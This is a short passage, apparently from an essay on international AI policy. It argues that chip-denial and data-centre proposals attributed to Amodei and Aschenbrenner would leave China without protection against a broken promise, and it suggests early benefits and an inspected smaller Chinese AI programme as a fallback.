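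These designs suit allies better than rivals. Amodei wants the coalition to deny advanced chips to its adversaries, and Aschenbrenner wants the largest data centres in the United States rather than in dictatorships. Their security concerns are understandable, since a rival could use the same chips and models to build weapons. But these policies would deny China the assets that would best protect it against a broken promise. The leader could still deliver medicines, money and defensive technology early, and let China keep a smaller AI programme of its own under inspection. That would give China something to fall back on, but it would also reduce the American lead.
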